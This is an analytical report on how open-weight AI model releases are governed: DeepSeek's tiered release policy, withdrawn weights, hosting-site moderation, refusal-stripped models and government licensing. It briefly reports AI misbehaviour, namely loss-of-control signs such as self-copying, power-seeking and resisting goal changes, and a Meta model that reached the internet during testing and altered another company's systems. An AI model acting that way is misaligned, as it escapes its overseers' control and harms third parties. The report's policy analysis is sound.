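Separately from the talks, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland since August 2023. Many of these services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply to DeepSeek's chatbot but exclude research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. They don't set out a procedure for approving weights that a company posts for download.

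The reported talks do not appear to have led to a general ban by early December 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and Alibaba released a Qwen4 model openly on 4 December, according to a headline on TechNode's page for *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). But the Alibaba model's name suggests it has only 35 billion parameters, so its release is weak evidence that the company could still publish its best model.

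Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced plans to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that publishing the weights is less dangerous. Guancha doesn't mention whether officials asked the companies to do this.

The government can also influence a release without a formal rule. It regulates the companies' hosted services, and public funds have invested in some developers. A company that received a private request to hold back a model might comply and give another reason, so the lack of a published ban doesn't prove that developers are free to decide.

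### What DeepSeek's December policy requires

On the evening of 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It repeated its commitment to open weights but set conditions for publishing its most capable models. The policy covers four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** The main concern is a model's ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** A model might make it easier to design, develop, obtain or use such weapons.
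- **Harmful manipulation:** A model might persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway someone who makes important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** People might no longer be able to reliably guide, change or shut down a model. The *Beijing News* (新京报) lists warning signs that include copying itself, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model may be able to do something, such as deceive people, without tending to do it. Liu (刘晓洁, 2026) reports this example from the policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

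Hosting and publishing need separate approvals, so DeepSeek could host a model it considered too dangerous to publish. Before publishing weights, it must test the model in all four areas with server-side filters switched off.

This is a weaker test than OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, because switching off the filters leaves the model's own safety training intact.

DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with two groups of existing models.

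| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least as strong as leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

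At L2, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and give priority to safeguards that still work after publication, which excludes most of those that protect users of its website. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article by the technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), lists several measures for open models, including filtering the training data, safety training, licence terms and a model card (a document describing the model and its tests). Filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, but a licence does little to stop someone planning a crime.

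A red line is a danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company bases its red lines on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets five across the four areas. Each depends on where people use the model, who the threat comes from and what the model enables them to do. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its V4 models in November. Concordia helped write the framework, so it knows the framework well but may be less likely than another tester to notice something missing from it.

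DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### One imaginary model at all three levels

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model called Lark, and its testers give it the following scores out of 100, where higher scores mean more dangerous abilities. The numbers are a simplification, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed limits.

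| Risk area | Lark | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Lark's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 58 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 81 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 55 | 70 | L1 |

Lark averages about 65, well below the leading closed model's 78, so it would look unremarkable in an overall ranking. Because DeepSeek grades each area separately, it can see that Lark is slightly better at manipulation than the closed model.

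DeepSeek might approve Lark for its website first, with filters to block attempts at mass deception. To publish the weights, it would need committee approval because of the cyber score. It would also need to show that Lark was safely below the red line for manipulation. If the experts thought Lark was too close to the line, the weights would have to stay private.

The company could then retrain Lark to be worse at manipulation. If the score fell to 76, Lark would be at L2 in that area, DeepSeek would no longer need to document a safety margin, and the committee could approve the release. But if Lark had only learned to refuse requests for manipulation, outsiders might restore the ability within days.

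### How a model can change level without changing

DeepSeek could also wait without changing Lark. Suppose that six months later another company publishes a model that scores 75 for cyberattacks and 83 for manipulation, and is at least as strong as the old open models in the other two areas. Lark would then be at L1 in all four areas. DeepSeek could publish the original version, which still scores 81 for manipulation, after a standard assessment and without asking the committee.

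Publishing Lark would now carry less marginal risk than it would have six months earlier, but the model is just as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned about this problem of the rising baseline.

DeepSeek's policy offers some protection against this. Its risk assessments must record a release's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one, and the company will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the policy requires a red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above. If open models had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could cross it too and still be at L1. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how thorough the standard assessment was.

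The upper reference point also moves, because L3 begins at the level of the leading closed models. Progress at OpenAI or Anthropic therefore makes it harder for a DeepSeek model to reach L3, however dangerous the model is. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January for safety reasons. If delays like this let DeepSeek catch up, more of its models would reach L3 and need a documented margin.

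The comparison uses closed models that customers can reach through an API, so it excludes models that a company keeps entirely to itself. It is less clear whether DeepSeek would include a model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially offered only to selected defenders. Including it would make L3 harder to reach and leave more of DeepSeek's models at L2.

Open models have recently been at least a few months behind closed ones, so most DeepSeek releases will probably be at L1 or L2. Whether DeepSeek's best models are published is therefore likely to depend more often on the committee's approval than on the safety margin.

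### Could the committee refuse Liang?

On paper, DeepSeek's ethics committee is more powerful than OpenAI's safety group. OpenAI's group makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can reject, whereas any open release at L2 or above needs the explicit approval of DeepSeek's committee. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee has a chair and two vice-chairs. It also receives reports of serious incidents and reviews major changes to the policy.

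DeepSeek's committee is much less independent than it sounds, because its members come from the company's own teams, including the product and operations teams, whose work depends on releases going ahead. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases. That could protect the test results from pressure, but both groups are represented on the committee that acts on the results.

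It's unclear whether the outside experts the company can invite would have a vote. National rules on ethics reviews, in force since December 2023, also set a minimum of seven members for such committees and require some to come from outside the organisation. DeepSeek may have appointed outsiders, but none appear in the list of teams reported by Zhidongxi and Yicai Global.

Several other details would affect the committee's power:

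- who appoints and dismisses the members
- whether Liang is one of them
- whether approval needs a majority or a unanimous vote
- whether a refusal is final

None of these is publicly known. If Liang appoints the members, he could replace those who refuse. Even if he doesn't, most of them presumably owe their jobs to a company he controls. He would also be in a strong position to change the policy, because the committee that reviews changes is mostly his own staff.

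Liang probably couldn't ignore a refusal without breaking DeepSeek's written rules, which may strengthen the position of safety staff who object to a release. They can now cite a procedure, and Liang would have to overrule them openly within the company. Before December, they would have been arguing against a founder who had said DeepSeek would never go closed and a company that had promised to release everything. But Liu doubts that a company will follow rules it sets for itself when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek has not yet had to choose between the two in public.

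The committee also controls only official releases. DeepSeek promises to protect its weights against theft and unauthorised publication, but it hasn't disclosed how many employees can copy them. In his 2024 interview, Liang said that any employee with an idea could use the company's training computers without approval. If access to finished weights is similarly relaxed, an employee could publish a model that the committee had refused to release.

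Outsiders will be able to check some of the committee's work. Each new model card must list the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including those of any outside tests, and give the reasons for publishing. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin at L3, where independent checking would be most useful.

The policy may no longer apply, since the summary disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day. Guancha reported no explanation. DeepSeek may have removed it to correct an error, or because it had reconsidered the policy. The policy requires a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under these rules, so the model card for its next major release should show which explanation is right.

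## Can a developer take published weights back?

In all five cases below, people could still get the weights after the developer withdrew the model. Readers had likewise saved copies of DeepSeek's release policy before it disappeared from the company's website.

| Model | What went offline | Time online | Who withdrew it | Reason given | What people could still get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | The weights | More than three days | Hugging Face | Risk of hate speech and harassment | Copies on other sites |
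| Galactica, November 2022 | The public demo | Three days | Meta | None | The weights, from Meta |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The weights | Hours | Microsoft | A missed safety test | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| VibeVoice, September 2025 | The code | About ten days | Microsoft | Misuse | The weights and copies of the code |
| Mage-Flow, summer 2026 | The weights | At least eight days | Microsoft | None | Copies on Hugging Face |

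### How Microsoft published WizardLM-2 by mistake

In mid-April 2024, a Beijing team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2 on GitHub and Hugging Face. The team had made it by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight language model that Mistral had released days earlier. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report by the news site The Information that Microsoft removed the model hours later, after realising that it hadn't gone through adequate safety testing. The report doesn't identify who noticed this or who ordered the removal.

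The team apologised on 16 April in a post that Android Authority reproduced. It had not released a model for months and didn't know the new release process, so it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. The team promised to run the test and then re-release the model, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*.

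It is less clear whose approval the team needed. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before publication. But in a policy statement for the British government, Microsoft had described a narrower role for the board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. The board would review a frontier model if the model reached capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on. A fine-tuned version of another company's open model might have fallen below those thresholds, so the team may have bypassed the board, or it may have missed only a test that Microsoft required of every model.

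Either way, at least one person on the team could publish weights under Microsoft's name before the required checks were complete. People elsewhere in the company had the formal authority to approve the release, but the upload process doesn't seem to have required their approval. The mistake is better evidence of this than a deliberate leak would be, because the researchers didn't have to get around any security measures. It doesn't show how many other Microsoft teams could have done the same.

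Microsoft could have prevented the mistake by giving the passwords for its public pages only to people outside the research team, who would check the test results before uploading anything. That wouldn't have stopped a researcher determined to publish, since the team had the files and anyone can open a personal account.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people who had downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft deleted it uploaded it again to the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also started hosting the model and kept it available. OctoAI saw a surge of interest after the withdrawal, partly from Reddit users who assumed the model must be toxic.

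OctoAI then had a partner company, Vijil, run a toxicity test. WizardLM-2's pass rate averaged 98.3% across nine categories, compared with 89.5% for the base version of Mixtral 8x22B. OctoAI also reported 92.9% for an older Mixtral chat model, but that model's category scores average 98.5%, about level with WizardLM-2.

OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and the test covered insults, threats and sexual content but not help with crimes. The result still suggests that the release did little harm of the kind Microsoft had forgotten to check for, because anyone could already download the base model, which was more toxic.

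### Four other withdrawals

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. He let the model post there over 30,000 times, then published it on Hugging Face with a video about the prank. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. After three days, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try or deploy it with one click.

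Hugging Face first kept the weights available on those terms "after a lot of internal debate", according to a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database. A researcher at the AI company Cohere argued that over a thousand people had already downloaded the model, so Hugging Face should remove the weights before more harm followed (The Algorithmic Bridge gives the exchange). Hugging Face, rather than Kilcher, then decided to restrict access. It hurriedly built a way to gate the model, and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient.

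Meta withdrew only the demo of its science model Galactica, though the model itself is often described as withdrawn. Vice reported that Galactica invented citations, some with real researchers' names, and returned nothing for searches such as "racism" and "AIDS". Meta paused the demo on 17 November 2022 without giving a reason. A notice on Weights & Biases' *Galactica* attributes the pause to the model's authors. According to a press passage that Hasnain quotes, LeCun, who had promoted the model, announced that the demo was offline and asked its critics, "Happy?"

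Meta's statement added that the models were available to researchers. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) took this to mean that researchers had to ask for them. But Galactica had launched with downloadable weights, and Meta AI's Hugging Face page (2022) lists five sizes, up to 120 billion parameters. Closing the demo probably still ended most casual use. At 16 bits per weight, the largest version takes up 240 gigabytes, far more than a home computer could handle.

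VibeVoice turns text into speech and can imitate a person from a short recording. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025, and by 4 September users had noticed that the code was gone. The next day, Microsoft (2025) said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples. Microsoft wrote in an earlier version of the notice, which survives in a copy of the page, that it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could never have met that condition, because other people already had the code and could change it.

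Volunteers maintained a copy of VibeVoice and added support for fine-tuning it to a new voice. When Microsoft released a smaller version that December, it supplied ready-made voices to reduce the risk of deepfakes and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. Such a restriction can at least apply to everyone who downloads the model, though skilled users may find a way around it.

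Microsoft's latest withdrawal was Mage-Flow, a small image generator that it released on 22 July 2026, according to KOCPC's *Microsoft open source Mage-Flow image model* (2026). Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* gives no reason for the removal. Microsoft may have been worried about misuse, but it could equally have found a copyright problem or missed another internal step. A Hugging Face user, M-vdBerg, offers what they describe as an unmodified copy, downloaded around 30 July, before Microsoft's page disappeared (*Mage-Flow*).

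### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can delete a model's page or block downloads from it. It can also leave the weights up but make them less convenient to use, as Hugging Face did when it turned off GPT-4chan's demo.

Gating is now a standard feature of Hugging Face. The site's *Gated models* page explains that users must sign in and share their username and email address with the model's author, who can ask further questions. Access is granted to individuals, never to organisations. If the files leak, as LLaMA's did, the author has a list of recipients to check.

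Model owners usually choose these settings, but the host can overrule them. The host can also act on someone else's complaint, as GitHub did when Meta asked it to remove copies of LLaMA. Or it can ask for more evidence, as Hugging Face did when Stability AI objected to Runway's release. Banks and card companies can influence hosts too. The image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment processors.

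Hosts don't use these powers consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A Hugging Face co-founder personally removed one Xi model, citing rules against impersonation that would seem to apply to the Biden models as well.

The number of models makes consistent removal difficult. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). In October Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed up, some of them with conditions on access.

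### Copies that hosts can't reach

A site can remove weights only from its own pages. When Civitai announced its ban, it gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, which soon held about 5,000 of them. In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five models that contained a Windows virus, but one copy was still available through Ollama, a program with its own library of models (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

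People also routinely copy models when nobody expects a removal. Volunteers compress popular models so they run on ordinary computers, and each compressed version is another copy. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models whose refusals somebody had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original. If Hugging Face deleted an original, its compressed versions would stay on other accounts.

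Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed versions. One of them, Triangle104, had produced 936 and has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A host that wanted to make these models scarcer could achieve more by acting against a few busy accounts than against thousands of small ones, at least until others took over the work.

Permissive licences weaken a developer's claim to have copies removed. Microsoft released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence. M-vdBerg cites that licence as permission for a copy on Hugging Face, and offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks. A licence doesn't oblige any site to host a model, so Hugging Face could still remove the copy under its own rules.

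Torrents avoid the hosts, but a torrent works only while somebody's computer is sharing the whole file. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises downloads of MIT- and Apache-licensed models that "can never be taken down", yet Pirate Face's list showed only one source for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model. If that source went offline after the original was no longer available, nobody could complete a new download. Small, popular models are much easier to keep available this way.

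### Does making a model harder to find reduce its use?

A developer that can't delete every copy of its weights may still be able to discourage people from using them. People could once try GPT-4chan with a single click. After Hugging Face blocked it, users of text-generation-webui, a program for running models, had to download the weights elsewhere, put the files in a particular folder and fetch two other components separately, according to the *GPT-4chan* page of the program's manual. These steps wouldn't stop a determined person, but many curious visitors would probably give up.

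The best evidence that convenience matters comes from 10a Labs, which found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. In their documentation, 43% mentioned Ollama, which can install a model with one command, and only 14% mentioned downloading from Hugging Face directly. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

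The rise in applications began in mid-2025, as Ollama was becoming easier to use and several months before the release of Heretic, a tool that automates the removal of refusals. After Heretic came out, the number of new uncensored models increased from about 89 a month to 338. This timing suggests that easy installation mattered more than having thousands of models to choose from.

The timing doesn't prove it, because models also improved during 2025 and AI made it easier to write software, so developers might have built more applications anyway. The study counted public projects, whereas a criminal would have good reason to keep a tool private. It also didn't measure how use of a model changed after somebody removed it. The surge of interest in WizardLM-2 shows that a withdrawal can attract users as well as deter them, at least while good copies are easy to find.

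Even a large drop in use may not reduce the danger by much. Suppose 1,000 people would try a model that was one click away, and 20 of them would use it to hurt someone. If removing it from the main sites deters 90% of the harmless users but only half of the harmful ones, 98 harmless users and 10 harmful ones remain. Halving the number of abusers could spare many victims if the model makes fake sexual images. But if it helps with biological weapons, and each harmful user has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster falls only from 64% to 40%.

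## Have governments ever stopped a release?

No government outside China is publicly known to have blocked or delayed a release of model weights, though officials may have made private requests that developers never disclosed. A government could in principle forbid publication beforehand, whereas a hosting site can remove a model only after its weights are public. In the nearest known case, in June 2026, the US government forced a company to switch off models it was hosting.

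### The closest cases

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to let any foreign person use two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

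Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved, as the administration had requested. OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

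The order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights. If it had published them at launch, an order a few days later would have come too late.

Political pressure may once have delayed a release of model weights. In 2022, some users blamed Anna Eshoo's complaint for the delay of Stable Diffusion 1.5. But Eshoo had no power to stop the release, and Runway published the model anyway.

Regulation has also affected who may use published weights. In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the European Union. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, but no official had ordered the exclusion.

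### What US officials could do

| Date | Step | Power over a weight release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Two senators' letter to Meta | None |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Could require information about the largest models, but not block them |
| July 2024 | Commerce Department advice on open weights | None |
| January 2025 | Export rule on closed weights | Licences for some private transfers, with published weights exempt |
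| June 2026 | President Trump's executive order on testing | None, since testing is voluntary |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | None, since the commitments are voluntary |

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley said that Meta had "put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors" by releasing LLaMA (Nover, in *Why Meta opened up*). Meta published Llama 2 about six weeks later. Two senators can question and embarrass a company, but forbidding a release would take a law. According to Nover, Meta's lawyers had warned before the first LLaMA release that an open model could attract regulators' attention, so the company had considered the risk and gone ahead.

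Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of widely available weights and to collect information from companies training the largest models. This included their safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and how the companies protected the weights. Officials could have learned from these reports how many organisations were able to leak a model. But a company that reported alarming results could still have published its weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

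NTIA carried out the study and advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. In the report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA warned that either publishing or restricting American weights could have unpredictable effects abroad, including a more fragmented internet.

The January 2025 export rule came closest to a licensing system for weights. It required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule's broad exemption for published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in China, but not to publish them to the whole world.

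The department defended the exemption by arguing that the benefits of open weights currently outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. The boundary therefore depended on what other developers published, as DeepSeek's policy later did. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

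The department still had its general export powers, which it used against Anthropic a year later. Cremean (2026) treats the Export Control Reform Act as central to US controls on AI exports. It is less clear whether the department could use those powers to stop a developer from publishing weights, because export rules have generally exempted technology that is freely available to the public.

### Does government testing cover open models?

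Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of advanced models for cybersecurity risks. Developers would give the government and selected partners access up to 30 days before release. Gao (高雅, 2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the order expressly ruled out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licensing system.

At first, the arrangement didn't cover open models either. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption on 5 August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Gao wrote that two people at a White House meeting confirmed it. Hess (2026) added in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that officials had no plans to publish the rules.

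Eight days later, the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all (PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). It isn't publicly known whether it did. The rules were still secret in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The word "voluntary" may understate the government's influence. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company could not realistically refuse once the White House considered its model a national security risk. The June order against Anthropic supports this view. If the government asked an American developer to postpone publishing a model's weights, the developer might well agree even if the law did not require it.

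The September accord, which Meta signed, is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. These checks could expose a problem with a model before Meta published it, but reports of the accord don't mention any commitment to withhold weights. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

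Members of both parties in Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, though Gao doesn't report how it would treat published weights. California already requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but its law doesn't let the state veto a release. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

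### The July 2026 open letter

Many technology companies expected much stricter rules that summer. Some proposals would have made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare.

On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mistral and Hugging Face were among 25 companies and organisations that signed an open letter against broad restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August, OpenAI had also signed, and the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, in *Open letters about AI development*).

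The signatories argued that open models let smaller organisations use AI without paying the highest prices, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also wrote that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace or reverse, but they opposed prohibition.

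Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, though that doesn't make their argument about defenders wrong. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run these models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers.

The letter's call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is one of its weaker parts. If a published model turns out to help people make biological weapons, the evidence will come too late to withhold the model. The letter also asks policymakers to avoid "premature" restrictions without explaining what evidence would justify a restriction.

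MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees with the signatories that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. But he thinks the industry's campaign went too far, because it also helped exempt open models from testing.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to do either, because publishing a model already reveals much of this information. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

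The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin points out. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Making a powerful model open doesn't make it less dangerous, and according to the Act's preamble, compliance may be harder to achieve once an open model is out. Developers of these models must meet the same documentation requirements as developers of closed ones. They must also test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, though protection against theft is of little use once anyone can download the weights.

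Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the EU threshold, although R1 roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models.

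The Commission's guidance also excludes from the exemption any licence that requires some commercial users to make a separate agreement. DeepSeek's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but Muse Spark Open's licence probably wouldn't, even if the model posed no systemic risk.

None of these duties requires a developer to get permission before publishing. A developer can assess a model, decide the remaining risk is acceptable and release the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that doesn't comply. This authority is stronger than any US power specific to open models, but it works best for models a company still hosts.

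### When a government publishes the weights

Some governments publish models themselves. The government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, the research centre that makes the Falcon models. In May 2023 the institute released Falcon 40B under a licence that required some commercial users to pay royalties, but switched to the permissive Apache licence within days. That September it released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models, with some restrictions on companies that wanted to sell access to it.

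The institute belongs to a government research council, so the state could presumably have stopped either release. It is unclear which officials approved them or whether anyone objected. Abu Dhabi had reasons to publish, including prestige and attracting researchers. A government with such aims, like a company's product team, may judge the risks more leniently than an independent regulator would.

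Abu Dhabi also depended on a foreign supplier. The institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips rented from Amazon, so the US government might have been able to obstruct the training by restricting access to them.

Other governments rely on weights that companies publish. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have national model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Officials in these countries would have to balance any new restriction against the needs of their own projects.

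### Should governments be able to refuse a release?

A licensing law would require developers to get official approval before publishing the weights of sufficiently capable models. Its main advantage is that an independent regulator could block a release even if the company's founder wanted it. At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace anyone who opposes a release, and Liang may have similar power over DeepSeek's ethics committee. A law could also reassure a cautious developer that its domestic rivals would have to wait for approval too.

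Gao reports that Anthropic supports mandatory tests and giving government the power to block high-risk models. That power would apply to Anthropic's own models, but it could also hold back cheap open competitors.

MacCarthy argues that a developer's plan to publish weights is no reason to test a model less. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during cybersecurity testing and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of that model's successor. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail their tests.

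A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. But the cases differ because the company hosting a closed model can close an abuser's account. A better answer is to test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base the licence on that result.

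A regulator could also allow a limited release, rather than only approve or refuse a full one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes deciding how widely to release a model based on an assessment of its risks. A model too dangerous to publish might still be suitable for vetted researchers, though they could leak it.

#### Enforcement across borders

A country can't make a foreign developer apply for its licence, and people abroad can share weights that it has banned. MacCarthy proposes regulating the American sites that host models and the cloud companies that run them. This would work best against very large models, which few people can run at home. Smaller models could still spread through torrents. He admits that foreign hosts and developers would remain a problem, and recommends cooperating with China and making access to the US market conditional on safety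 tests.

The value of refusing a licence therefore depends on how long it would take someone outside the country to publish an equivalent model. If the US had refused Muse Spark Open in October 2026, most attackers could have used Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 instead. But if an American company had wanted in April to publish a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a refusal might have kept those abilities from attackers for about five months.

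Refusals could also push users towards foreign models. An August 2026 article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China but would help Chinese models spread. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says the greatest potential threat to the country's lead is policies that impede domestic open models. These arguments are weaker if China restricts its own releases, and the American think tank CNAS has said that draft Chinese export controls may be a step towards that.

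Export licences are also a poor way to prevent misuse at home. According to another article in Just Security, developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access but do little to stop domestic criminals.

#### Free speech

In the United States, a licensing law might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein share an encryption program and a paper describing it. A district court ruled that both were speech, according to a Lawfare article. The government later relaxed its encryption rules, and the Supreme Court never decided the question.

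Weights differ from Bernstein's program because people can't read them to learn how the model works. They are closer to a machine's settings than to an explanation of it. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them. Another Lawfare article also warns that courts could strike down AI laws that aren't precise about what they regulate.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. These could resemble the rules the Supreme Court set for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling and prove that the film was unprotected. Similar rules for weights would stop regulators from blocking a model indefinitely by never finishing their review, but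 would also pressure them to decide before testing was complete.

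## How many people could have released a model on their own?

Licensing laws and company ethics committees do little to stop someone who already has a model's weights and is willing to break the rules. The risk of an unauthorized release therefore depends on how many people can copy the weights and how likely each person is to publish them.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts only if she thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. Because their judgements differ, the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them has badly underestimated the harm.

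For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did so, reportedly expecting that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

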